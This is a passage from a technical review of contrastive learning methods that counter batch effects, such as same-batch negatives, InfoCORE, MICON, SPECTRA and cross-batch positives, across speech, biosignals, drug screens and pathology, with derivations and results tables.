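With mixed-speaker negatives, the codes captured speech content less well than the raw spectrogram, which had an error rate of 27.0%. Same-speaker negatives corrected this. But without the codes, a small neural network could still identify the speaker almost perfectly, even with same-speaker negatives. Removing the reward for encoding the speaker had a large effect when speaker information used up scarce codes, but it did not make an encoder with ample capacity discard that information.

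Tsai and colleagues also tried their method on three photograph collections, treating each as a batch. With ordinary negatives, training on a mixture of the collections lowered accuracy on all three compared with training on each alone, while negatives from the same collection raised it.

| Training | CIFAR-10 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) | SUN 397 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One collection, ordinary negatives | 92.67 | 53.42 | 70.89 |
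| Mixture, ordinary negatives | 91.13 | 50.38 | 68.23 |
| Mixture, same-collection negatives (weak version) | 94.23 | 57.01 | 74.23 |

The collections differ in resolution, which makes them easy to recognise, but they also differ in subject. SUN 397 contains scenes, while the others contain mostly objects. The experiment did not measure how much information about the collection remained in the embedding.

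### The same content in different places

An encoder can meet the conclusion of Proposition 2 exactly and still be useless for comparing batches, because suppression concerns the overall distribution of embeddings, not where any particular content lies.

Take an optimal encoder and rotate all the embeddings from each batch *b* by a rotation *R*<sub>*b*</sub> of its own. For two embeddings *u* and *v* from the same batch,

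$$(R_b u)^\top (R_b v) = u^\top R_b^\top R_b v = u^\top v$$

The rotation leaves all similarities within the batch unchanged. With same-batch negatives, the loss depends only on these similarities, so it doesn't change either. If the embeddings of each batch covered the sphere evenly before the rotation, they still do afterwards, so the new encoder also suppresses the batch.

For example, an encoder might place four equally common phenotypes at four points on a circle, with plate B's points rotated by 90° relative to plate A's.

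| Phenotype | Angle on plate A | Angle on plate B |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 0° | 90° |
| Elongated | 90° | 180° |
| Flat | 180° | 270° |
| Branched | 270° | 0° |

A quarter of the cells on each plate lie at each angle, so a classifier could predict the plate from the embedding no better than chance. But a phenotype classifier trained on plate A would mislabel every cell on plate B. Testing that classifier on a held-out plate would reveal this fault, which the usual test of predicting the batch would miss.

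The proof of Proposition 2 allows such encoders because it builds the optimal encoder from a separate mapping for each value of the shared feature and does not require the mappings to agree. A theorem in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) has the same kind of ambiguity. Under certain assumptions about the data, an encoder that minimises InfoNCE recovers the factors that generated the data, but only up to an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). When all comparisons are within a batch, the loss does not force this matrix to be the same for every batch.

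In practice, one network processes all the batches, and networks tend to map similar images to similar embeddings. To rotate plate B's embeddings, the encoder would have to recognise the plate in every view and treat it differently, which would not lower the loss. The risk is probably greatest when batches look so different that this tendency does little to align them.

### Speaker differences in a trained speech encoder

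Speech data can show whether this happens. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined CPC-big, an encoder trained with same-speaker negatives on 6,000 hours of audiobooks. Its error rate in matching sound sequences was 3.38% when all the speech came from one person and 4.11% when the sequence to be matched came from someone else. Large arbitrary rotations between speakers would have made matching across speakers much harder, so the small difference rules them out.

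The encoder still retained information about the speaker. A linear classifier given a single 10-millisecond frame identified which of 40 speakers was talking with an error rate of 0.45%. Subtracting each speaker's average embedding raised the speaker error rate to 76%, while the phoneme error rate stayed at 25.2%. The directions that separated speakers were nearly at right angles to those that separated phonemes. Much of the speaker information was therefore a constant shift for each speaker, which left the phonemes in much the same arrangement for everyone.

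Liu and colleagues say it remains unexplained why the encoder learned the speaker at all. The form of the loss may explain part of this. In this kind of model, the score of a candidate *u* is exp(*p*ᵀ*u*), where *p* is the model's prediction of the positive. If the encoder adds the same vector *d* to all outputs for one speaker and the prediction stays the same, every candidate's score is multiplied by exp(*p*ᵀ*d*). This factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the loss, so a speaker-specific shift leaves the loss unchanged. The explanation is incomplete because Liu and colleagues tested a later layer, and the encoder need not learn a shift just because it leaves the loss unchanged.

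The shift is only part of the speaker information. In *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, Van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021) standardised CPC-big's embeddings to give each utterance a mean of zero and a variance of one. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 93.4% to 14.8%, but a small neural network's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 89.0%. A simple correction after training can therefore make speaker information much harder to decode linearly without removing it.

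### Brain and heart recordings

In electrical recordings of the brain (EEG) and heart (ECG), each person acts as a batch. Electrodes sit slightly differently on each person, but people's anatomy and physiology differ too, so the difference between two people's recordings is only partly technical. *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for Biosignals* (Cheng, Goh and colleagues at Apple, 2020) compares two approaches, negatives drawn from the same person and adversarial training against a classifier that identifies the person.

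The EEG data came from volunteers who imagined moving their right fist, left fist, both fists or both feet. The encoder was trained on data from 90 people and tested on 16 others. Linear classifiers were then trained to recognise the four movements, using either data from the 90 people or part of the data from the 16. Another classifier identified which of the 16 people a recording came from.

| Training | Movement, classifier trained on other people (%) | Movement, classifier trained on the same people (%) | Identifying the person (%) |
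|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negatives | 49.4 | 46.6 | 88.6 |
| Same-person negatives | 49.9 | 46.4 | 68.4 |
| Adversarial | 49.8 | 50.3 | 73.0 |
| None (random weights) | 36.3 | 32.9 | 55.9 |

Same-person negatives removed the most information about the person but hardly changed movement accuracy. They reduced accuracy at identifying people from 88.6% with ordinary training to 68.4%, which is closer to the 55.9% obtained with an untrained encoder. Guessing would give 6.25%, so even an untrained network passes on a good deal of information about the person. Adversarial training left slightly more of this information but did better on movements when the classifier learned from the same people.

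Same-person negatives made less difference on ECG recordings from 47 people. Accuracy at identifying which of 22 people a recording came from fell only from 84.7% to 81.6%. Classification accuracy, averaged over the classes, fell from 66.3% to 65.1% for heartbeats and from 49.4% to 46.0% for heart rhythms, both within the variation between runs. Cheng and colleagues note that the beat and rhythm classes are unevenly distributed among people, so information about the person helps with classification. Adversarial training worked best on these recordings with a very small penalty, which left most of that information in place.

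Contrastive training with same-person negatives gave a better starting point for fine-tuning. After the whole EEG encoder was fine-tuned with movement labels, its accuracy on new people was 53.9%, compared with 52.6% after ordinary contrastive training and 50.6% without pretraining.

Whether same-person negatives are suitable depends on whether the labels vary within a person. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks in which each person has several labels over time, such as imagined movements, from those in which each person has one, such as diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. In a diagnostic task, all of a person's recordings have the same diagnosis, so same-person negatives remove the reward for encoding the disease as well as the reward for encoding the person's identity.

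### Positives from the same person

The opposite choice is to take the positive from a different recording of the same person and the negatives from anyone. This rewards the encoder for capturing information about the person, which suits speaker verification, as the results with positives from other videos showed.

This choice is harmful when the goal is to remove a batch effect. If the positive in the four-plate example were a random other image from the anchor's plate, the two images would reliably share only the plate. An encoder could reach the lowest possible loss, about 4.16, by capturing the plate alone, and capturing the phenotype would not help.

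In EEG, the choice again depends on the task. Some contrastive methods in Li, Yan and colleagues' survey pull together recordings of the same task from different people, while others push different people's recordings apart. Separating people is risky for diagnosis, because a classifier can memorise each person's label. The survey cites cases in which accuracy exceeded 95% when the same people appeared in training and testing, but fell to around 60% on new people.

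Same-batch negatives also require enough samples from each batch. A random mini-batch from a screen like RxRx1 contains too few from any one plate, so researchers have to choose the samples in each mini-batch deliberately. Sampling this way is impossible if a batch has only a few samples, or if the confounder is continuous and no two samples have exactly the same value.

*Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (Tsai, Li et al., 2022) addresses this by using all the samples in a mini-batch and giving more weight to those with similar values of *Z*. If *Z* is age, for example, people aged 70 to 90 would get the most weight for an 80-year-old. The same approach could work for the date of an experiment or a well's position on a plate. It helps little with plate numbers, because plate 12 is not necessarily more like plate 13 than like plate 40.

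## How well do same-batch negatives work in practice?

Methods for laboratory data can seldom use same-batch negatives alone. A batch may have too few samples to supply them, and the methods often change the positives too. Four designs handle these problems differently: one for single-cell sequencing, two for drug screens and one for pathology.

### CONCORD: one dataset per mini-batch

CONCORD, a method for combining single-cell datasets, stays closest to the pure form of same-batch negatives. Qin Zhu and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2026. Each positive pair is two altered copies of one cell's gene counts. The network has a single hidden layer, and CONCORD corrects for batch effects through how it selects cells for each mini-batch.

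1. The program picks one dataset and fills a mini-batch entirely or mostly with its cells.
2. It repeats this until the mini-batches cover all the datasets.
3. It shuffles the order of the mini-batches.
4. The encoder trains on them one at a time with a contrastive loss, so nearly all of an anchor's negatives come from its own dataset.

Shuffling matters because one network has to work for every dataset. Many steps in a row on one dataset would fit the weights to that dataset and undo part of what the network had learned from the others.

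With mini-batches drawn uniformly from the pooled cells, the encoder separated the datasets. With CONCORD's mini-batches, it placed cells of the same type from different datasets close together. The loss alone does not guarantee this, because each dataset's embeddings could be rotated separately without raising it. The shared network probably aligned the datasets, and its single hidden layer limits its capacity to learn a separate mapping for each one.

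CONCORD also has a "leaky" setting, in which a small share of each mini-batch comes from other datasets. If that share is 5%, encoding the dataset lowers the loss by only −ln 0.95 = 0.05. The benefit is that the encoder sometimes has to tell cells from different datasets apart, which should help most when the datasets share few cell types. Strict sampling rewards spreading every dataset over the whole sphere, so blood cells from one dataset could overlap with lung cells from another, and the loss would not separate them.

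CONCORD's batch-correction scores were high but not the highest among the methods compared. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because a method can also raise these scores by mixing cells that really differ.

The program can also draw part of a mini-batch from the close neighbours of one cell, which gives harder negatives and finer distinctions between related cells. Too much of this local sampling harmed the embedding. An encoder trained almost entirely on close neighbours rarely compares distant cell types, so the loss does little to determine their arrangement.

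### InfoCORE: weighting the negatives

*Removing Biases from Molecular Representations via Information Maximization* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfoCORE, a method designed for drug screens whose batches are too small for strict same-batch sampling. InfoCORE trains one encoder on the chemical structures of drugs and another on their measured effects on cells. The loss resembles CLIP's, with a chemical structure in place of the caption. Given one drug's measured effect, the model must pick out that drug's structure from those of other drugs.

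A drug's chemical structure contains no information about the lamp or stain used, but it can still reveal the batch, because laboratories do not always assign drugs to batches at random. If a laboratory tested a family of similar molecules in one batch, a model could recognise the batch from the cells and the family from the structure, and rule out every candidate outside that family.

InfoCORE keeps all the negatives but gives more weight to those that probably come from the anchor's batch. For a measured effect with embedding *g* from batch *b*, the loss is

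$$-\log \frac{e^{f(g,\,d_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, e^{f(g,\,d_i)}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad w_i = \alpha\,\hat p(b \mid g) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p(b \mid d_i)$$

Here *d*₁ is the embedding of the matching structure, the other *d*ᵢ are negatives, and *f* is the similarity score. The probabilities come from two small classifiers that predict the batch from an embedding. The full loss averages this term with the reverse term, in which a structure is the anchor and the candidates are measured effects.

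The constant α sets how much the weights differ. At α = 1, every candidate has the same weight and the loss reduces to CLIP's. At α = 0, if the classifiers always predicted the right batch, candidates from other batches would have weight zero, which is strict same-batch sampling.

Suppose the classifiers assign the anchor's batch a probability of 0.8 when given the anchor or a negative from the same batch, and 0.02 when given a negative from another batch. The same-batch negative then counts 2.9 times as much as the other-batch negative at α = 0.33, which Wang and colleagues used for gene-expression data. At α = 0.83, which they used for Cell Painting, it counts only 1.2 times as much, so training on those images stayed close to ordinary CLIP.

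Estimated probabilities have an advantage over recorded batch numbers because the weights can reflect how confounded each batch is, which varies because some batches contain related molecules and others a random selection. The weights also become equal once the embeddings no longer reveal the batch. But equal weights turn the loss back into CLIP's, which rewards encoding the batch, so training should settle at a point where some batch information remains.

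Training alternates between the encoders and the classifiers. In the drug experiments, the encoders treated the weights as constants, so they received no gradient for making the classifiers fail. Any benefit therefore came from the weighting, not from adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues derive the loss from a bound on the conditional mutual information, the same target as in conditional InfoNCE:

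$$I(Z_d; Z_g \mid X_b) \ge -L_{\text{weighted}} - L_{\text{classifier}} - H(X_b)$$

*Z*<sub>*d*</sub> and *Z*<sub>*g*</sub> are the embeddings of the structure and the measured effect, and *X*<sub>*b*</sub> is the batch. The first loss is the one above, averaged with the same loss with structure and effect swapped, and the second measures how far the classifiers' probabilities are from the true ones. The entropy of the batches, *H*(*X*<sub>*b*</sub>), is fixed, so lowering the two losses raises the bound. Unlike the bound for conditional InfoNCE, this one allows negatives from any batch.

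### InfoCORE against strict conditioning

InfoCORE clearly outperformed strict same-batch negatives and CLIP in a simulation with small batches. The simulation had 1,250 artificial drugs with five kinds of effect, spread over 25 batches. Training used half of the drugs, about 25 per batch. A linear classifier identified the kind of effect from InfoCORE's embeddings of the measurements with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 45.1% for strict same-batch negatives, 44.2% for CLIP and 20% for guessing. Accuracy at identifying the batch was 5.6% for InfoCORE, 7.8% for strict same-batch negatives and 8.6% for CLIP, compared with 4% for guessing.

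The real data were gene-expression profiles for 17,753 drugs, from about 1,000 batches, and Cell Painting profiles for 30,204 drugs, from 97 batches. Wang and colleagues held out a fifth of the drugs. The table gives the percentage of measured effects for which the model ranked the right structure first, either among all the held-out drugs or only among those from the same batch.

| Method | Gene expression, all drugs | Gene expression, same batch | Cell Painting, all drugs | Cell Painting, same batch |
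|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.03 | 1.58 | 0.02 | 1.59 |
| CLIP | 5.96 | 12.23 | 7.23 | 13.20 |
| Strict same-batch negatives | 1.93 | 12.76 | 1.31 | 13.20 |
| InfoCORE | 6.39 | 14.03 | 6.93 | 13.26 |

CLIP and InfoCORE used MoCo's queue of past negatives, which strict conditioning could not use because it would need a separate queue for every batch. The queue hardly matters for gene expression, where CLIP scored 5.81% and 11.97% without it, and InfoCORE scored 6.34% and 13.88%.

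The same-batch columns are the better test of content because knowing the batch cannot help there. On gene expression, InfoCORE beat both alternatives by more than the variation between runs. On Cell Painting, the three methods were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because batch effects are stronger in gene-expression data. The high α for Cell Painting is another possible reason.

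Strict conditioning did very badly when the model searched all the drugs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having only a few hundred negatives per batch, which they say is too few for the model to generalise. The rotation argument fits the results better, because too few negatives should also have hurt the search within a batch, where strict conditioning did slightly better than CLIP on gene expression. The loss never compared drugs from different batches, so nothing made their similarity scores comparable. Part of the drop may also be intended, because a model that recognises the batch can rule out most of the drugs in the full search, and strict conditioning is meant to remove that shortcut.

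The gene-expression data also provide a cleaner test of same-group negatives, with cell lines as the groups instead of batches. The profiles came from nine cell lines, and the differences between them dominate the data. Wang and colleagues therefore trained all the methods by alternating between random mini-batches and mini-batches from a single cell line, with negatives from that line only. When they trained CLIP on random mini-batches alone, its accuracy fell from 6.01% to 5.02% among all the drugs and from 12.40% to 10.74% within a batch. The within-batch drop is almost as large as InfoCORE's advantage over CLIP.

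Fine-tuning the structure encoder for other tasks gave smaller differences. On seven sets of drug properties, such as toxicity, the average AUC after training on gene expression was 78.3% for InfoCORE and 77.6% for both CLIP and strict conditioning. An untrained network on the same chemical features reached 75.9%. In predicting how well cancer cells survive a drug, strict conditioning explained 16.0% of the variance and InfoCORE 14.8%.

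### MICON: untreated cells as negatives

MICON, a method Yu introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses the untreated wells on nearly every plate in a drug screen. These wells have the plate's batch effects but not the drug's effect.

1. The program draws treated images at random from the whole dataset.
2. For each one, it draws a second image of cells that received the same compound. This is the positive, and it may come from another run or laboratory.
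3. It adds images of untreated wells from the same plates as the treated images.
4. The loss pulls images of the same compound together and pushes them away from images of other compounds and from the untreated wells.

Encoding the plate can now raise the loss, because if an anchor's positive comes from another plate, an encoder that groups images by plate places the untreated cells closer to the anchor than the positive is.

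The training also uses chemical structures. A small network takes the embedding of an image of untreated cells, along with a compound's structure, and predicts the embedding the cells would have after treatment. A second contrastive loss compares this prediction with real images of treated cells.

Few negatives come from the same plate as the image they are compared with. Each mini-batch has 64 images, of which half were untreated in the experiments with eight compounds and an eighth in those with 301. The program spreads the untreated images over as many plates as it can, so a treated image has roughly one untreated counterpart from its own plate in the eight-compound experiments and usually none in the 301-compound experiments. Most negatives are images of other compounds from anywhere in the dataset.

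### MICON across laboratories

Yu tested MICON on part of the JUMP collection, using eight compounds with strong effects and six laboratories. The test matched each test well to the most similar well from another run or another laboratory, then checked whether both had received the same compound. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes a version of MICON without chemical structures. In the "new laboratory" columns, the test wells came from a laboratory the encoder had not trained on.

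| Embedding | Match in another run | Match in another laboratory | New laboratory, match in another run | New laboratory, match in another laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CellProfiler | 36.6 | 9.3 | 39.3 | 7.4 |
| SimCLR | 37.8 | 16.6 | 34.5 | 9.1 |
| DINOv3 | 42.4 | 19.2 | 33.5 | 11.0 |
| MICON, images only | 56.6 | 25.2 | 48.1 | 10.2 |
| MICON | 62.2 | 28.4 | 51.6 | 11.3 |

MICON did far better than SimCLR when both used the same network, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs and then kept mostly frozen. But every method did worse than guessing when the encoder had to match wells from a new laboratory with wells from the others, so robustness to the laboratories in the training data did not carry over to a new one.

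A simple correction after training removed much of this failure. It rescales each plate's embeddings so that the untreated wells on every plate have the same spread in all directions. MICON's accuracy in the hardest test rose from 11.3% to 32.5%, and even CellProfiler's rose from 7.4% to 30.4%. The embeddings must therefore have already contained information about the compounds but encoded it differently for each laboratory, much as the rotation argument describes.

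The correction also narrowed MICON's lead over SimCLR, from 11.9 percentage points to 1.9 for matches between familiar laboratories. In the new laboratory, the lead was still 6.6 points. Yu concludes that, besides being robust to batches, MICON recognises the effects of compounds better, and the remaining leads support this. However, rescaling based on untreated wells could give any embedding a large part of the original advantage.

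Guessing among 301 compounds would be right 0.33% of the time. MICON correctly matched 11.9% of wells across runs and 3.9% across laboratories, compared with 5.6% and 1.4% for SimCLR and 8.5% and 3.3% for DINOv3. On compounds absent from training, MICON correctly matched 4.9% of wells across runs, compared with 3.5% for CellProfiler and 2.2% for SimCLR.

Yu also tested whether compounds with the same mechanism lie close together. On JUMP images, 16.2% of compounds were significantly close to others with the same mechanism using MICON, and 14.4% using SimCLR. On a separate image collection, the figure was 11.2% for both methods.

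These experiments do not show how much the untreated wells contributed, because the ablation kept them and removed the chemical structures. Without the structures, accuracy between familiar laboratories fell from 28.4% to 25.2%. This image-only version still beat SimCLR by 8.6 points, but the two methods differ in their positives as well as their negatives. The image-only version's positives rely on compound labels, which SimCLR does not use, and with only eight compounds its training task is close to ordinary classification.

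The untreated wells could also impair training in a larger screen. Many compounds have no visible effect, but the loss pushes their images away from those of untreated wells. Yu notes that this might be a problem and that the compounds in these tests were mostly chosen for strong effects. If untreated wells always occupied the same positions on a plate, for instance, an encoder could use position to separate them from wells with ineffective compounds.

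### SPECTRA: candidates from one other condition

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* presented SPECTRA in November 2026. SPECTRA retrains existing pathology encoders on matched acquisitions, using only the PLISM slides as training data. PLISM's makers cut thin neighbouring sections from a block of 46 kinds of human tissue, stained them with 13 versions of H&E and scanned each on seven scanners. This gives 91 combinations of stain and scanner, with the same 16,278 locations in each.

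SPECTRA trains on 50 conditions, one for each combination of five scanners and ten stains. The other 41 conditions each include a scanner or stain that the encoder never trains on.

1. Each training step picks two conditions, A and B, and 900 locations. That gives 1,800 image patches.
2. A patch from condition A is the anchor, or query.
3. All 900 patches from condition B are candidates. The one from the query's location is the positive, and the other 899 are negatives.
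4. The loss is InfoNCE with a temperature of 0.07. Every patch from A serves as a query in turn, and then the two conditions swap roles.
5. Training changes only small added layers, called adapters, with less than 5% as many parameters as the encoder.

All the candidates have the same scanner and stain, so the encoder can't use either to identify the positive. The design also avoids the rotation problem because the query comes from a different condition. If the encoder rotated condition B's embeddings relative to condition A's, the positive would no longer match the query and the loss would rise.

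An earlier method, ScanGen, combined positives from different scanners with negatives from the same scanner. But it left the encoder frozen and trained an added network to predict a single mutation in lung cancer, so it did not produce a more robust encoder for other uses.

### Gains on seven encoders

The table shows three measures before and after SPECTRA's training, averaged over three runs. The robustness index is PathoROB's average. Stain retrieval is the accuracy of finding the same location under another stain in the PLISM test described earlier. The AUC is an average over 38 tasks, such as predicting mutations and tumour grade, on CPTAC, a public cancer collection.

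| Encoder | Robustness index | Stain retrieval | AUC on CPTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.696 → 0.897 | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 0.682 → 0.912 | 0.660 → 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.761 → 0.913 | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 0.560 → 0.883 | 0.664 → 0.690 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 0.830 → 0.915 | 0.673 → 0.690 |
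| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 0.597 → 0.931 | 0.661 → 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.696 → 0.903 | 0.679 → 0.688 |

Every encoder improved on every measure, and the least robust ones gained most on the robustness index. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.02 to 0.78 on Camelyon, where it had grouped patches almost entirely by hospital. Training on PLISM, whose stains and scanners come from a single institution, made the encoders more robust to hospitals elsewhere. MICON, by contrast, did not generalize to a new laboratory.

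Retrieval across scanners reached at least 99.1% for all seven. Retrieval across stains stayed lower, partly because neighbouring sections do not contain exactly the same cells. This mismatch is also a risk in training, because the loss pushes the model to ignore real differences between two sections.

Same-batch negatives improved robustness much more than they improved performance on practical tasks. Nearest-neighbour accuracy at recognising tissue in PathoROB's own images changed by −0.5 to +0.3 percentage points. When predicting gene activity from tissue images, the mean correlation rose by 0.002 to 0.017 for all seven encoders, although some individual tasks got worse.

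### How PathoROB chose the checkpoints

SPECTRA's developers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. They measured the robustness index every 50 steps and kept a checkpoint (a saved version of the encoder) from around where the index levelled off. The final PathoROB scores are therefore somewhat too favourable, as *Contrastive fine-tuning* acknowledges. The gene-activity and CPTAC results do not have this problem, because those data were not used to choose the checkpoint.

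The selection bias is probably small for the encoders that improved most. Phikon-v2's index was 0.470 before training and 0.836 for the chosen checkpoints. In a separate run with larger mini-batches, it was 0.824 at step 750, a point fixed in advance. Virchow2's index rose by only 0.048, so selection could account for a larger share of its improvement.

All 21 chosen checkpoints came from steps 100 to 200 of a 500-step schedule, while the learning rate was still rising. By then the encoder had processed at most 360,000 patches, less than half the training set. This short training fits the earlier evidence that a scanner shifts all embeddings in roughly the same way, because a small adjustment could largely undo such a shift.

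### The number of conditions per step

SPECTRA's developers varied the number of conditions in each training step for Phikon-v2, with 3,600 patches per step throughout. Each setting had one run.

| Conditions per step | Locations per condition | Negatives per query and candidate condition | Robustness index at step 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 150 | 149 | 0.802 |
| 12 | 300 | 299 | 0.809 |
| 6 | 600 | 599 | 0.814 |
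| 2 | 1,800 | 1,799 | 0.824 |

The index was slightly higher with fewer conditions, but the number of negatives also increased. Using 50% more locations with the same number of conditions changed the index by less than 0.01, so more negatives alone may not explain the trend. This was tested only with 24 and 12 conditions.

The experiment also does not test same-condition negatives. Even with 24 conditions per step, SPECTRA compares the query with one condition at a time, so the candidates in each comparison always share a scanner and stain. All the settings raised the index by more than 0.33, and they differ from one another by only 0.022.

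Another ablation tested how SPECTRA weights negatives from the same kind of tissue as the query. SPECTRA's loss has two equally weighted parts, one for the encoder's summary of the whole patch and one for an average over the patch's smaller regions. It counts same-tissue negatives about 20 times as much in the first part and leaves them out of the second. Compared with weighting all negatives equally, this raised the robustness index by 0.009 for Phikon-v2 but changed it by at most 0.003 for four other encoders, one of which scored slightly lower. It also lowered classification scores on THUNDER, a collection of pathology tests, in 14 of 15 comparisons.

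### Lower scores on TCGA and in calibration

The clearest losses were on TCGA-uniform, a THUNDER test of sorting TCGA patches into 32 classes. Across seven encoders and three kinds of classifier, scores fell in 20 of 21 cases, by five points on average. Nearest-neighbour scores fell by 2.5 to 10.9 points and linear-classifier scores by 0.9 to 6.6. The smaller losses with linear classifiers suggest that some of the information was still in the embedding but had less influence on which patches lay close together.

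Each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so an encoder that recognises the site can infer the cancer. A lower score may therefore mean that the encoders stopped using this shortcut, or that they lost information about the tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning* does not distinguish between these explanations.

The average calibration error, which measures the gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, also rose for four of the seven encoders. For three of these, the rise exceeded the variation between runs. Midnight-12k's error, for example, rose from 2.9% to 3.8%. Much of the increase came from BRACS, a breast-tissue set with only 570 test images. Without it, the average error rose for only two encoders. OpenMidnight 1.1's error fell from 5.8% to 4.4%.

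### What the sampling itself contributed

MICON and SPECTRA changed the positives as well as the negatives, and the new positives could account for much of their success. In the four-plate example, encoding the plate lowered the loss by 1.39 because the positive always came from the anchor's plate. If the positive is equally likely to come from any of the four plates, knowing the anchor's plate rules out none of the 256 candidates, so encoding the plate doesn't lower the loss, even when the negatives come from all four plates.

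SPECTRA's matched positives alone should therefore remove most of the reward for encoding the scanner. Same-condition candidates might still help, for example by making the remaining comparisons usefully harder, but the theory does not predict a large additional effect. The same applies to MICON, whose positives often come from another plate and which has few same-plate negatives.

CONCORD and the cell-line experiment are better evidence for same-batch sampling because they kept the positives the same. CONCORD's comparison with uniform sampling indicates that same-dataset negatives can bring datasets together without matched cells or labels. Drawing each mini-batch from one cell line raised CLIP's accuracy within a batch by 1.7 percentage points, though differences between cell lines are biological and easier to recognise than most batch effects. InfoCORE's results also indicate that drawing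 negatives only from the same batch can make embeddings from different batches hard to compare, and that keeping some weight on negatives from other batches avoids this.

Same-batch negatives should thus matter most where positives from another batch are impossible to get, such as when sequencing destroys the cell. Nobody has yet measured the value of same-batch negatives where matched acquisitions exist. Retraining SPECTRA with the same positives but negatives from many scanners and stains would measure it.

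## Which other changes to training help?

Drawing negatives from the same batch removes the reward for encoding the batch, but it does not penalise batch information in the embedding. Researchers have also tried taking the positive from another batch, training the encoder against a classifier that predicts the batch, and normalising each batch separately inside the network. Much of the evidence comes from encoders trained with labels or without negatives, so it is less clear what these changes add to a contrastive loss.

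### Positives from another batch

If the positive in the four-plate example is always an image of the same treatment from a different plate, an encoder that captures only the plate makes the positive harder to identify. When images from the same plate have a cosine similarity of 1 and images from different plates have −1/3, the loss at a temperature of 0.1 is about 17.5, compared with 5.55 for an encoder that captures nothing. Capturing the effect of the treatment still lowers the loss, because the anchor and the positive share it.

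The positive is never on the anchor's plate, so knowing the plate could in principle rule out 64 candidates. An encoder that captures only the plate cannot rule them out, because it makes images from the same plate at least as similar as images from different plates.

Pairing samples requires knowing which ones share their content. In a drug screen, researchers know this from treatment labels, and in pathology they know it from scanning the same slide more than once, as in the data behind SPECTRA. Without either, they have to guess the pairs, as in CLAIRE for cells and the clustering methods for speakers.

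The two samples must also share no technical effects. Many screens repeat the same plate layout, so a compound sits in the same well on every replicate plate. Its images then share any effect of that position, such as faster drying near the edge, which the encoder can still use to match them.

### Cross-batch consistency learning

Fredin Haslum and colleagues tested cross-batch positives on DINO and BYOL, neither of which uses negatives. They used the HUVEC cells of RxRx1, with 16 runs for training, four for validation and four for testing. Ordinary DINO takes two large and six small crops from one image. The cross-batch version picks two images of the same treatment from different runs and takes one large and three small crops from each.

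The full method, Cross-Domain Consistency Learning, makes two further changes to DINO. It replaces DINO's single running average of the teacher's outputs with a separate one for each batch, to spread every batch evenly over the outputs. It also adds a loss term that discourages different components of the output from carrying the same information.

The table shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier identifies treatments in new runs, out of 1,139 possible treatments. The third column gives its accuracy after the researchers rescaled each run's embeddings using the mean and spread of its control wells. The last column gives the kBET score for batch mixing on the training runs, as a percentage.

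| Training | Treatment (%) | Treatment, rescaled (%) | Run mixing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 14.3 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| BYOL | 9.4 | 15.1 | 0.0 |
| DINO, cross-batch positives | 41.5 | 55.3 | 2.3 |
| BYOL, cross-batch positives | 42.1 | 47.4 | 35.4 |
| Full method | 53.6 | 63.1 | 10.5 |
| Classifier trained on treatments | 51.4 | 53.5 | 15.8 |

Changing the positives nearly tripled DINO's accuracy, but its embeddings still separated the training runs almost completely. The projection head may have removed run information from its output while the embedding kept it, as happened with rotation in SimCLR. Rescaling then raised accuracy by another 14 points, which suggests that some of the remaining differences between runs were simple shifts or stretches.

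How well a model mixed the runs was a poor guide to its accuracy. With cross-batch positives, BYOL mixed the runs far better than DINO, but it was barely more accurate before rescaling and less accurate after rescaling.

Cross-batch positives require a treatment label for every image, which plain DINO does not use. The classifier is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same labels. After rescaling, the full method was 9.6 points more accurate than the classifier. When both trained on only half the treatments, its lead grew to 12.3 points (54.5% against 42.2%).

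On a second screen, with 570 treatments, Fredin Haslum and colleagues tested whether a compound's nearest neighbour among other compounds had the same mechanism. The full method was right 14.3% of the time and the treatment classifier 11.3%. After fine-tuning with mechanism labels, the scores were 22.6% and 21.0%, while a network pretrained only on photographs reached 21.8%. The full method's advantage largely disappeared after fine-tuning, since the remaining differences are much smaller than the variation between test splits. Most plate layouts in this screen were repeated about five times, so plate position could also have helped the encoder match images during training.

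### CWA-MSN

*Efficient Cell Painting Image Representation Cross-Well Aligned Masked Learning via Siamese Network* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CWA-MSN, which also pairs images of one treatment from different wells. It hides 15% of the patches in one image and none in the other, then trains the encoder to give both embeddings the same pattern of similarities to 1,024 learned reference vectors, called prototypes. A further loss term keeps the encoder from assigning every image to the same few prototypes, so the method needs no negatives.

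Huang and colleagues trained on about 199,000 images of cells treated with 7,401 compounds. They tested on a separate collection in which 736 genes had been switched off one at a time. They computed the similarity of every pair of genes and selected the 5% most similar and the 5% least similar pairs. The score is the percentage of known gene relationships, taken from four databases, that appear among the selected pairs. Random embeddings score about 11%.

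| Encoder | CORUM | hu.MAP | Reactome | StringDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWA-MSN | 38.6 | 44.7 | 15.8 | 32.7 |
| Same method, both views from one well | 28.1 | 33.0 | 13.0 | 26.1 |
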